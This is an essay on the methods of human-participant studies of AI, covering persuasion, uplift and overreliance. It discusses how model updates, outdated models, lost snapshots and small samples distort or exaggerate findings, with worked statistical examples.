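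Persuasion studies can reduce the problem by giving both groups a chatbot, as in the traffic study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an AI label made a negligible difference, which suggests that knowing about the AI does not always matter much.

Some people now refuse to take part in studies if they might have to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, had this problem when it repeated a study of experienced software developers. In the first study, developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Using AI tools from early 2025 made the tasks take 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The second study began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *2026 02 24 uplift update* (METR, 2026) describes the second study's results as an unreliable signal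 of AI's current effect.

The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so both were consistent with no effect. Some developers had declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay than in the first study probably made recruitment harder too.

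If developers withhold tasks from a study, it can underestimate the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold 40% of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only about 19%, even with unlimited data.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's earlier work found that developers' estimates of the benefit were unreliable. Time records were also doubtful for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

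METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it would require more developers for the same statistical power, and those who rely most on AI would have even more reason not to take part.

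## How changing models date results and prevent replication

AI slowed software developers down in METR's first study and apparently sped them up in its second. By the second study, the tools had improved, the developers had more practice, and some were holding back tasks from the study, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the difference in results.

A participant study measures how one system affected one group of people at one time, so its result can go out of date. The provider may update the model while the study is running, or a better model may come out before the paper does. People also get used to AI, and a year later they may react differently even to the same model.

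### Updates during a study

A researcher preparing a cybersecurity experiment told Paskov and colleagues that the publicly available models could at first run code and install Python tools. Later, the "same exact model" began to refuse many more requests, and the team had lost access to the earlier version. In a three-month study, the researcher said, a team that didn't know about such an update would be "comparing apples and oranges". Providers can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools around an unchanged model, often without announcing it.

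Versions of a model that share a name can differ considerably. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 and 11.76 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

Suppose the traffic team tests its ordinary chat in February and a chat with a warning label in April, and OpenAI replaces the older version with the newer, more persuasive one in March. If the warning lowers persuasion by 3 points, the team will measure 8.6 points without it and 8.8 points with it, and conclude that the warning is useless. If the team instead randomly assigns people to both conditions in both months, half of each group will talk to each version. The averages will be 10.2 points without the warning and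 7.2 points with it. The 3-point difference is correct, but each average mixes results from the two versions and doesn't show how persuasive either one is.

Random assignment helps only if an update reaches both groups equally, as Paskov and colleagues point out. Some products now choose between models request by request. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, cites a disclosure by Anthropic that requests to Claude Fable 5 could go to Opus 4.8 instead if they triggered certain safeguards. In a study of deception, an assistant instructed to lie would probably trigger safeguards more often than an honest one, so the two groups might be talking to different models.

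Researchers usually protect a study from model changes by using a model snapshot, a dated version of an AI model that stays fixed. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee access to a snapshot for the length of a study and give version identifiers for the whole system, including its settings. A team without such a guarantee can record the date of every chat and send the model the same test questions each day. These checks would reveal a sudden rise in refusals but probably not a small change in persuasiveness.

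A trial that uses a frozen model snapshot for several weeks measures something slightly different from what ordinary users experience, because the product they use keeps changing. A team that wants to know how a product affects its users may reasonably accept the updates and describe its result as the product's average effect over those weeks.

### Newer models before publication

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published evaluations trail the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly papers, for language-model research dated between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidate records. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, for example in medicine, law or programming.

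They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For 12,668 papers, they could work out the gap between the best model tested and the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by 4.07 points a year.

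That gap exists on the day of testing, before any delay in writing and review. The average gap to the best model available in the month of publication grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026.

The size of the median gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text could be analysed report when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure may be lower because testing usually takes place closer to a year before publication than six months, or because researchers who are careful enough to record the date tend to choose newer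 models. The gap was positive and growing under every delay they tried, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

*Frontier Lag* covers evaluations of language models in general and does not single out participant studies. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a large gap between the tested model and the frontier does not make a result false. They did not rerun any of the evaluations to see whether newer models would change the conclusions.

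The newest or largest model may not be the most persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, Grok 3 moved opinions by 9.05 points, less than the newer GPT-4o. Yet by outside estimates Grok 3 had used more computing power than any other model in the study, and GPT-4o was probably much smaller. A team that tested only Grok 3 would have underestimated how persuasive AI already was.

Using an old model is a bigger problem when the paper draws conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts generalised this way, and the share appears to be rising. A reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" in a 2026 abstract cannot tell that the researchers tested a cheap 2024 model with its reasoning mode switched off.

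### Which findings age fastest

For his audit, Iacono chose 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and looked up when the newest model in each had come out. The median age of that model when the work appeared was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. In 35 of the 40 papers and reports, at least one of the models already had a public successor, but only three clearly described repeating some of the tests with a successor.

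Iacono selected this small sample by hand to cover many kinds of work and did all the coding himself. It can't show how common the problem is across the field. The difference between journals and preprints may also partly reflect which papers he chose. In three of the preprints, all posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. His measure uses the newest model in each paper, so it understates the age of the evidence when the main experiment used an older one.

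Iacono's more useful contribution is to separate a model's age from what he calls claim currency, meaning how well the evidence still supports a claim after models and products have changed. "The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved British adults' opinions by 11.76 points" will remain an accurate report of an experiment. "Chatbots move opinions by 12 points" may be wrong within months. He expects rankings of models and statements about what AI can do to age quickly, along with descriptions of how a product behaves. Findings about people and institutions should last longer. He has not tested these expectations, but they are a sensible way to sort claims about persuasion, overreliance and deception:

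| Claim | What it mainly depends on | Likely ageing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion: model A persuades better than model B | The exact versions | Fast |
| Persuasion: a chat persuades more than a written message | How people respond to conversation | Slow |
| Deception: the assistant refuses to argue for a falsehood | Training and safety filters | Fast, possibly overnight |
| Deception: people fail to notice most false claims | How plausible the claims are, and people's habits | Moderate |
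| Overreliance: people accept 40% of wrong answers | How convincing the errors are, and people's habits | Moderate |
| Overreliance: people without feedback do not learn which assistant to distrust | What people are able to check | Slow |

Some evidence already supports the second row. Hackenburg and colleagues first measured the advantage of a chat over a written message with GPT-4o, and it was slightly larger with GPT-4.5, at 3.60 points. The finding held when the model changed, though this comparison covers only two models from one company.

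Findings that AI cannot do something tend to become outdated sooner than findings that it can, because the next model may succeed where an earlier one failed. If one model has persuaded people to believe a falsehood, it remains true that a model can do so, whatever later models are like. This matters for uplift studies of dangerous tasks, where the reassuring result is that the AI did not help.

Estimates of overreliance can become outdated because both the model and its users' habits change. According to Iacono, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions resembling real web searches. Suppose the older model gets 10% of answers wrong and users accept 40% of the wrong ones, so 4 answers in every 100 mislead them. With 45% fewer errors and the same habits, that number falls to 2.2. If users notice the improvement, check less and accept 60% of the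 wrong answers, the number is 3.3. A study of the older model may then underestimate how often users accept the new model's wrong answers, even though it overestimates how many answers mislead them overall.

For claims that are both important and likely to change, Iacono recommends retesting a small, well-chosen part of the original study on a newer model. This works well for benchmarks, since a few dozen difficult questions cost almost nothing to rerun, but it is much less useful for persuasion studies, because small samples of people give noisy results. With a standard deviation of 25, a retest with 200 people per model could reliably detect only differences of at least 7 points, twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

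### When people change

Even if researchers keep a model fixed, its users' skill with AI can change. One of the experts who spoke to Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how much an AI system helps people today with how much it will help after they have had a few years to get better at using AI. An experiment with today's participants measures only how much the system helps now, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it will help later.

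The technology available to control groups changes too. Another expert pointed out that control groups always have some technology, and that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants such as Copilot. The expert said some of those tools "used to be called AI" but that people no longer think of them that way. If an ordinary search page now shows an answer written by a language model, a control group limited to web search still has access to AI.

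An improving baseline can hide a large change in what people can do. Suppose that in 2024, 30% of people complete a difficult task using ordinary tools and 50% complete it with a new AI model. By 2027, 45% succeed with ordinary tools, which have improved, and 60% succeed with the latest model. The measured uplift has fallen from 20 percentage points to 15, although more people can now do the task with the best available help. If the task is dangerous, the lower uplift is falsely reassuring. One of the experts called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting both groups' success rates, as well as the difference, would let readers see the rise.

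### Repeating a study

An exact replication repeats a study with the same model snapshot, instructions and procedure, but with new participants from the same population. It tests whether the original result was a fluke or a mistake. A new-model replication keeps the procedure and changes the model, to test whether the finding applies more widely. If the second study disagrees with the first, the possible reasons depend on what has changed:

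| | Same snapshot | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soon afterwards | Chance or error | Chance, error or the model |
| Years later | Chance, error or changes in people | Any of these |

Suppose the traffic study is repeated with a new model and finds an effect of 2 points instead of 6. With 200 people in each group, each estimate has a standard error of 2.5, so the difference between them has a standard error of 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5 points. A gap of 4 points could easily arise by chance even if the two models are equally persuasive. The results would not be enough to conclude that the new model is safer or that the first study was wrong, though readers might draw either conclusion.

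Exact replication requires the original model, but providers withdraw old versions, and outsiders then cannot obtain them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model that anyone can download and keeping a copy. Such models can also be persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues added their reward model to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which was at least as large as the effect of the older GPT-4o.

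An open model could also serve as a fixed point of comparison. Suppose it moves opinions by 6 points in 2025, when a commercial model moves them by 9. Two years later, the open model moves them by only 4 points, and a new commercial model moves them by 9. The two commercial models look equally persuasive, but people have become harder to persuade, and the new model's lead over the open one is 5 points instead of 3. This reasoning assumes that the change in people affected all the models equally. The comparison also needs large samples because it involves four averages. Detecting the 2-point increase in the lead would take 4,900 people in each of the four groups.

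Missing version numbers are a more avoidable obstacle. Only seven of the 40 records in Iacono's audit identified the exact model version tested. "GPT-4o" could mean either of the versions that differed by 3.50 points, and "ChatGPT" could mean almost any model OpenAI has released under that name. Papers also omit settings, such as the prompting method and access to tools. Of the 3,052 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could check every relevant setting, 36 reported them all.

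Some developers withhold details needed to repeat their studies, for security or commercial reasons. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the documents companies publish about their models often leave it unclear what an uplift study involved, including whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

Transcripts of the conversations become more valuable once a model is gone, because they are the only record of what it said. Other researchers can use them to count its false claims or check whether it followed its instructions. Without transcripts, a second team whose model persuades fewer people can't find out whether that model argued differently from the first. Transcripts can't fully replace the model, because new participants can read an old conversation but can't interrupt it or ask their own questions. Teams also have good reason to be careful with transcripts, since people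 tell chatbots private things.

Repeating a comparison within one project avoids some of these problems, but the models can still change between tests. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their reward model on commercial models a second time and found a small gain that the first test had missed. They had dropped GPT-3.5 and added Grok 3 and the newer GPT-4o, so the results could differ because of the models or by chance. Combining the tests gave a gain of 0.63 points.

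### How a second model changed a claim

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare case of a team repeating a comparison between AI and people using another model. In February 2025, the team recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some participants acted as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, about 350 chatted with a human persuader, about 350 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 answered alone.

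For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. One question was whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", a people who never existed, had lacked a written language. For questions about future events, such as the weather in two weeks, persuaders received recent trends instead of the answer. The most persuasive humans and the most accurate quiz takers earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic payment.

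The main outcome was the share of answers that matched what the persuader was arguing for:

| Persuader's goal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8) |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Truthful persuasion raised this to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human. Deceptive persuasion lowered it to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that AI was already more persuasive than people with money at stake, whether it argued for the truth or against it.

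Schoenegger and colleagues later ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and compared about 700 people, including those who had talked to the human persuaders. DeepSeek beat the humans when arguing for wrong answers, but not when arguing for right ones. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive, compared with people who took the quiz alone. They now describe AI's advantage as "conditional rather than universal", and they retitled the paper to say that it examines when and why models persuade better than people.

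The narrower claim is better supported, but the second experiment does not show that DeepSeek is worse than Claude at truthful persuasion. The team did not randomly assign participants to Claude or DeepSeek, or to DeepSeek or a human, since the human persuaders came from the first experiment. Any change in participants between the experiments would therefore look like an effect of the model.

Chance could also explain why the truthful result held for Claude but not for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had the same 3.5-point advantage as Claude, an experiment with about 350 people in each group and the same spread of scores would fail to detect it about 27% of the time. It would almost never miss a 10-point advantage.

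Claude's advantage over human persuaders in truthful persuasion had been fragile from the start. When Schoenegger and colleagues left out 12 questions that more than 90% of people had answered correctly on their own, that advantage fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, while the advantage in deceptive persuasion remained close to 10. A truthful persuader has little room to improve on a human one when people already know the answer.

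People also adapted quickly in the first experiment. Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the humans on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The lead shrank because Claude's deceptive persuasion became less effective, while people kept accepting its truthful advice. With the same model and the same people, a three-question quiz would have shown a much larger advantage than a ten-question one.

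For their first experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues put their code and related data online, printed the instructions they gave Claude, and named the exact model snapshot, dated 22 October 2024. But Anthropic retired that snapshot in October 2025, eight months after the experiment, so other teams can no longer replicate it exactly. A newer model might refuse the original instructions, which told Claude that its partner had agreed to a game in which lying was allowed. A team replicating the experiment would then need new instructions, and could no longer separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording.

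## Why small studies exaggerate effects or miss them

When a repeated study finds a smaller effect than the original, the model or its users may have changed, or the original estimate may have been too high. In small studies, the estimates that attract attention are usually too high, even when the researchers made no mistakes.

### How significance inflates an estimate

Suppose an assistant really moves opinions by 1 point, and a team tests it with 100 people per group. With a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is above 6.9 points or below −6.9. The team therefore gets a significant result only if chance adds at least 5.9 points to the true effect or subtracts at least 7.9.

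If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 941 would find no significant effect. About 47 would find that the assistant persuaded people, by an average of 8.4 points, and the other 12 would find an effect in the opposite direction, averaging about 8 points. All 1,000 estimates together would average the true effect of 1 point, so the error comes from looking only at the 59 significant ones.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two measures of this error. The exaggeration ratio is how many times larger than the true effect a statistically significant estimate is on average, ignoring its direction. Here it is 8.3. A sign error is a statistically significant estimate that points in the wrong direction, as about one in five do here. If D is the true effect, s is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

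power = Φ(D/s − 1.96) + Φ(−D/s − 1.96)

sign error rate = Φ(−D/s − 1.96) / power

In this example D/s is 0.28, so the two terms in the first formula are 4.7% and 1.2%. The power is their sum, about 6%, and the sign error rate is 21%. Gelman and Carlin find the exaggeration ratio by simulating many studies and averaging the significant estimates.

The next table keeps 100 people per group and changes the true effect.

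| True effect (points) | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Sign errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 8.3 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 3 | 14% | 8.7 | 2.9 | 2% |
| 6 | 40% | 9.4 | 1.6 | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 11.2 | 1.1 | almost none |

The third column barely changes, so a reader who sees only significant results learns little from a 9-point estimate about whether the true effect is 1 point or 6. Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb is that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%.

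The traffic study had 200 people per group and found an effect of 6 points. If the true effect were 3 points, statistically significant estimates from studies of that size would average 6.3, so an assistant with half the observed effect could have produced a similar result by chance.

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 Americans in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, almost the same as in the invented study.

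The true effect in these formulas has to come from outside evidence, such as larger studies of similar questions. A small study's own significant estimate is always large, so using it makes the study look powerful. Suppose a team finds an effect of 8.3 points and uses that figure to plan a follow-up with 80% power. They would calculate that they need 143 people per group. If the true effect is 1 point, the follow-up will again have a power of about 6%, and reaching 80% would take 9,800 people per group.

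Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. Gelman (2016) wrote that he would not typically use them, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025) found this surprising, since the original paper recommends such calculations both before and after a study. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends alternatives, including the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant. Unlike the exaggeration ratio, it can be calculated without guessing the true effect. In the invented study, it is 6.9 points.

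In *Powerful Myths*, Lengersdorff and Lamm object to dismissing a significant result just because the study had low power. They are right that the strength of the evidence matters. If the team with 100 people per group had found an effect of 14 points, a true effect of 1 point would be hard to defend, because it would produce an estimate that high only about once in 8,500 studies. An estimate of 7 points is much weaker evidence, and readers can infer very little from it about the size of the effect.

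### What makes the selection stronger

Journals have long preferred significant results. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the high success rates in published research reflected missing non-significant results rather than high power in most studies. If journals published all 59 significant studies of the assistant and a tenth of the other 941, readers would see 153 papers. Of these, 39% would be significant, although each study had only a 6% chance of reaching significance. The average published effect would be 2.4 points instead of 1.

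Press coverage can filter the studies again. If reporters write only about estimates above 10 points, they will cover about five of the 1,000 studies, and those estimates will average 11 points.

Selection also happens within a study. A team that measures ten unrelated opinions, each with a true effect of 1 point, has a 46% chance of at least one significant result. If another team runs the same study and also gets a significant result, it will probably be for a different opinion. If both report only their significant results, they will seem to have made separate discoveries.

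Flexible analysis works in a similar way. A team could reasonably compare either the groups' second ratings or their changes from the first rating. If the assistant has no effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. Running both and reporting the better one raises the chance to about 9% if the two ratings correlate at 0.5. Choosing whom to exclude or which subgroup to examine after seeing the data raises it further, even if the researcher does so in good faith.

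Preregistration means publicly recording the main outcome, sample size, exclusions and analysis before seeing the results. This makes it harder to pick an outcome or analysis afterwards, provided the plan is specific and someone compares it with the paper. It also leaves a public record of studies that are never published. But it does not require journals to publish dull results, and it does not make the sample larger. If all 1,000 teams had preregistered their studies, the 59 significant estimates would still be eight times too large on average.

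### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

Small studies also lead people to dismiss real effects. If the assistant's true effect were 3 points, 86% of studies with 100 people per group would fail to detect it, and the researchers might conclude that the assistant does not persuade people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a careful uplift study, shows how hard such a result is to interpret. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The researchers preregistered the trial, and the people assessing the results did not know who had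 used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. To reliably detect a doubled success rate, they would have needed about 320 people per group, each spending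 eight weeks in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a model that combined all five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a Bayesian interval, so if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside it. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the tasks. The 22 results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because the same people produced them all and had to finish early steps to reach later ones.

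The choice of analysis can determine whether a result is statistically significant, as it did for the cell culture task. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both analyses, but a team that wanted a positive result could have reported only the second.

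The researchers conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures, but acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. Their wording is reasonable if "substantially" means by a factor of more than 2.6. The finding offers little reassurance to a government that would worry about a doubling, and it would be a mistake to read it as "AI does not help novices".

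*Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) found no effect of ChatGPT on students' work but states that a small effect could have gone undetected. Gong and colleagues calculated that 37 people for one family of models and 30 for the other would be enough to detect weak agreement about which variants were better, and they had 50 for each. This supports their view that any shared preferences are subtle, but not the stronger claim that there are none. They also note that their sample was larger than is usual in the field, but the usual sample is too small, so exceeding it doesn't show that theirs was large enough.

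### Showing that an effect is negligible

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to show that an AI label made a negligible difference. If a team sets its bounds at 3 points either way, it tests whether the effect is below 3 and whether it is above −3, each at the 5% level. Passing both is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

Imagine that two teams both estimate an effect of 0.5 points:

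| People per group | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −5.3 to 6.3 | Cannot rule out an important effect |
| 1,089 | −1.3 to 2.3 | Effect is smaller than 3 points either way |

Neither result is significant, but only the second is evidence that the effect is negligible. To show that an effect is negligible, the interval must exclude every effect that matters, because any value inside it could be the true one. If a shift of 2 points could decide an election, the second study is also inconclusive.

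Equivalence tests need large samples. If the true effect is zero, a team needs about 1,190 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within 3 points of zero. That is slightly more than the team would need to detect a 3-point effect. If the true effect is 1 point, it needs about 1,930 per group. Teams can be tempted to widen the bounds until their confidence interval fits, so they should justify the bounds by what would matter in practice and preregister them.

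Researchers who worry only about harm in one direction need to test only that side. A safety team could check whether the upper end of the interval is below the largest increase in risk it would accept.

### Mixed results in research on AI apologies

Small studies can appear to contradict each other even when the effect is the same in all of them. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews 85 papers and other records on whether AI systems should apologise for their mistakes. It calls low statistical power one of the most prominent limitations of this research and lists ten studies with non-significant results despite "a good possibility of an underlying effect". It also warns that non-significant findings are less likely to be published, which can make it harder for researchers to get the resources for better studies.

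For example, experiments on apologies that express regret have had mixed results. Harland and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers express regret in different ways, from "I am really sorry" to a robot covering its face. That is plausible, but small samples could also produce mixed results. Suppose these apologies always raised trust by half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and every study had 32 people per group. Each study would have a power of about 52%, so nearly half would find no significant effect.

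One of the inconclusive studies had about 32 people per group, and its researchers blamed the small sample. Harland and colleagues point out that other studies had found significant effects with similar numbers, including one with about 17 per group. This does not show that 17 people are enough, because in a simple comparison of two groups that size, an estimate has to be at least 0.67 standard deviations to be significant. A small or medium effect can therefore reach significance only if the study overestimates it. Gelman and Carlin call it a common misconception that a significant result from a low-powered study is especially impressive.

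Harland and colleagues recommend larger samples, or clearer apologies and better measurements when larger samples aren't possible. They also ask researchers to report the exact words of each apology and to include a group that receives no apology. These changes would make it easier to combine small studies, but only if those with non-significant results are also available.

### When a small study is enough

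Researchers often defend small samples by saying they are looking for large effects. This is a good argument only if they have reasons to expect a large effect other than the small study's own results.

*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports experiments with about 25 people on ways for an artificial agent to communicate with a human partner. The estimated power was 41% for one comparison but 90% for another, which had a larger effect. The paper calls the second result robust, but both power figures were calculated after the experiments. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from a single experiment's outcome, because an effect overestimated by chance also makes the power look higher than it is.

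Many questions involve effects that are not large. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) estimated the highest power each study could have reached if it had used its whole sample for one comparison. By that estimate, roughly half the studies had 80% power to detect a medium effect, but almost none had 80% power to detect a small one.

Small studies are also useful for testing whether a procedure works at all. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) describes a classroom project with few students and no control group, and presents it mainly as a test of whether the teaching method is feasible. But the paper also calls the students' gains "meaningful evidence of instructional impact", which is too strong a claim because the students might have learned as much from ordinary teaching.

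A test with a handful of people can reveal a common design fault but will often miss a rare one. If a warning label misleads a quarter of users, a test with 12 people has a 97% chance of including at least one person who is misled. For a fault that affects 1% of users, the chance of including someone affected is 11%.

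## What small studies led researchers to believe

Several early experiments on persuasive chatbots were small, and other researchers and journalists drew broad conclusions from them. Later studies have confirmed some of those conclusions and narrowed or overturned others.

### Personalised persuasion

An early worry about chatbots was that they would use personal data to tailor their arguments to each voter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's personality, political orientation and other traits. It was unclear whether personalisation would also help in a live exchange.

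Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, tested how persuasive GPT-4 is in debates with 820 Americans recruited through Prolific. Each person took part in one ten-minute debate on a question such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. A computer randomly assigned them a side to defend, whatever they believed, and an opponent, who was either another participant or GPT-4. In two of the four conditions, the opponent also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each condition had 150 debates, except the one where a human opponent received these details, which had 110.

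Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers compared the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's side. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% chance means odds of 40/60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.7% gives 1.21, or a 55% chance.

| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more, compared with an ordinary human opponent | 95% interval |
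| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% |
| Human with personal facts | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% |

Only the top row is significant, but both GPT-4 rows compare GPT-4 with humans, so they do not show what personalisation added. Salvi and colleagues also compared the two GPT-4 groups with each other and reported a p-value of 0.04. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, had 900 participants and almost the same estimates. It repeated the p-value and said that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without personalisation.

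In September 2026, more than 15 months after the journal article, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that a calculation error had made the p-value wrong and that the correct value was 0.07. GPT-4 with personal facts had 48.7% higher odds of persuading people than GPT-4 without them (interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation. Personalised GPT-4's advantage over human opponents is still significant.

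Salvi and colleagues think the study probably had too little statistical power for this comparison, and the wide interval supports them. The study would have had 80% power only if personalisation raised the odds by about 84%, which is more than personalised GPT-4's whole estimated lead over humans.

The change in opinion was also small in absolute terms. In the preprint's data, people who debated personalised GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 steps towards its side on the five-point scale. With 150 debates, the interval is about −0.05 to 0.33, so they may not have moved at all. People who debated another human moved 0.22 steps the other way, towards the side they were defending. Salvi and colleagues suspect people partly persuade themselves when they have to argue a case. This movement in the human debates accounts for more than half of GPT-4's advantage, and it might not occur in an ordinary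 chat where nobody has to defend a position.

Two larger studies found much smaller gains from personalisation, or none. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment. Their models had richer information than GPT-4 had in the debates. The simplest method gave the model each person's first rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine facts about demographics and politics, one to train the model and the other to train a second program that chose among its replies.

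Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. Some people read a generic message and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored ones were not clearly better. The researchers estimate they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points.

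| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Ten-minute debate, side assigned | Chat about one's own opinion | Reading one message |
| Personal data | Six background facts | First rating and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | Traits and beliefs from a survey |
| Gain from personalisation | 48.7% higher odds (−2.9% to +127.6%) | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) | No clear difference |

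These results are compatible. If the standard deviation is between 15 and 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 3% to 5% higher odds, well inside the corrected interval from the debates. The debate study would have produced a significant result only slightly more often with an effect that small than with no effect.

Better personalisation may have a larger effect. Salvi and colleagues argued that someone running a disinformation campaign could use much more detailed data than six background facts. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that some hard-to-obtain information might matter more than the traits they used. None of these experiments gave the AI a person's private messages or months of their conversations with a chatbot.

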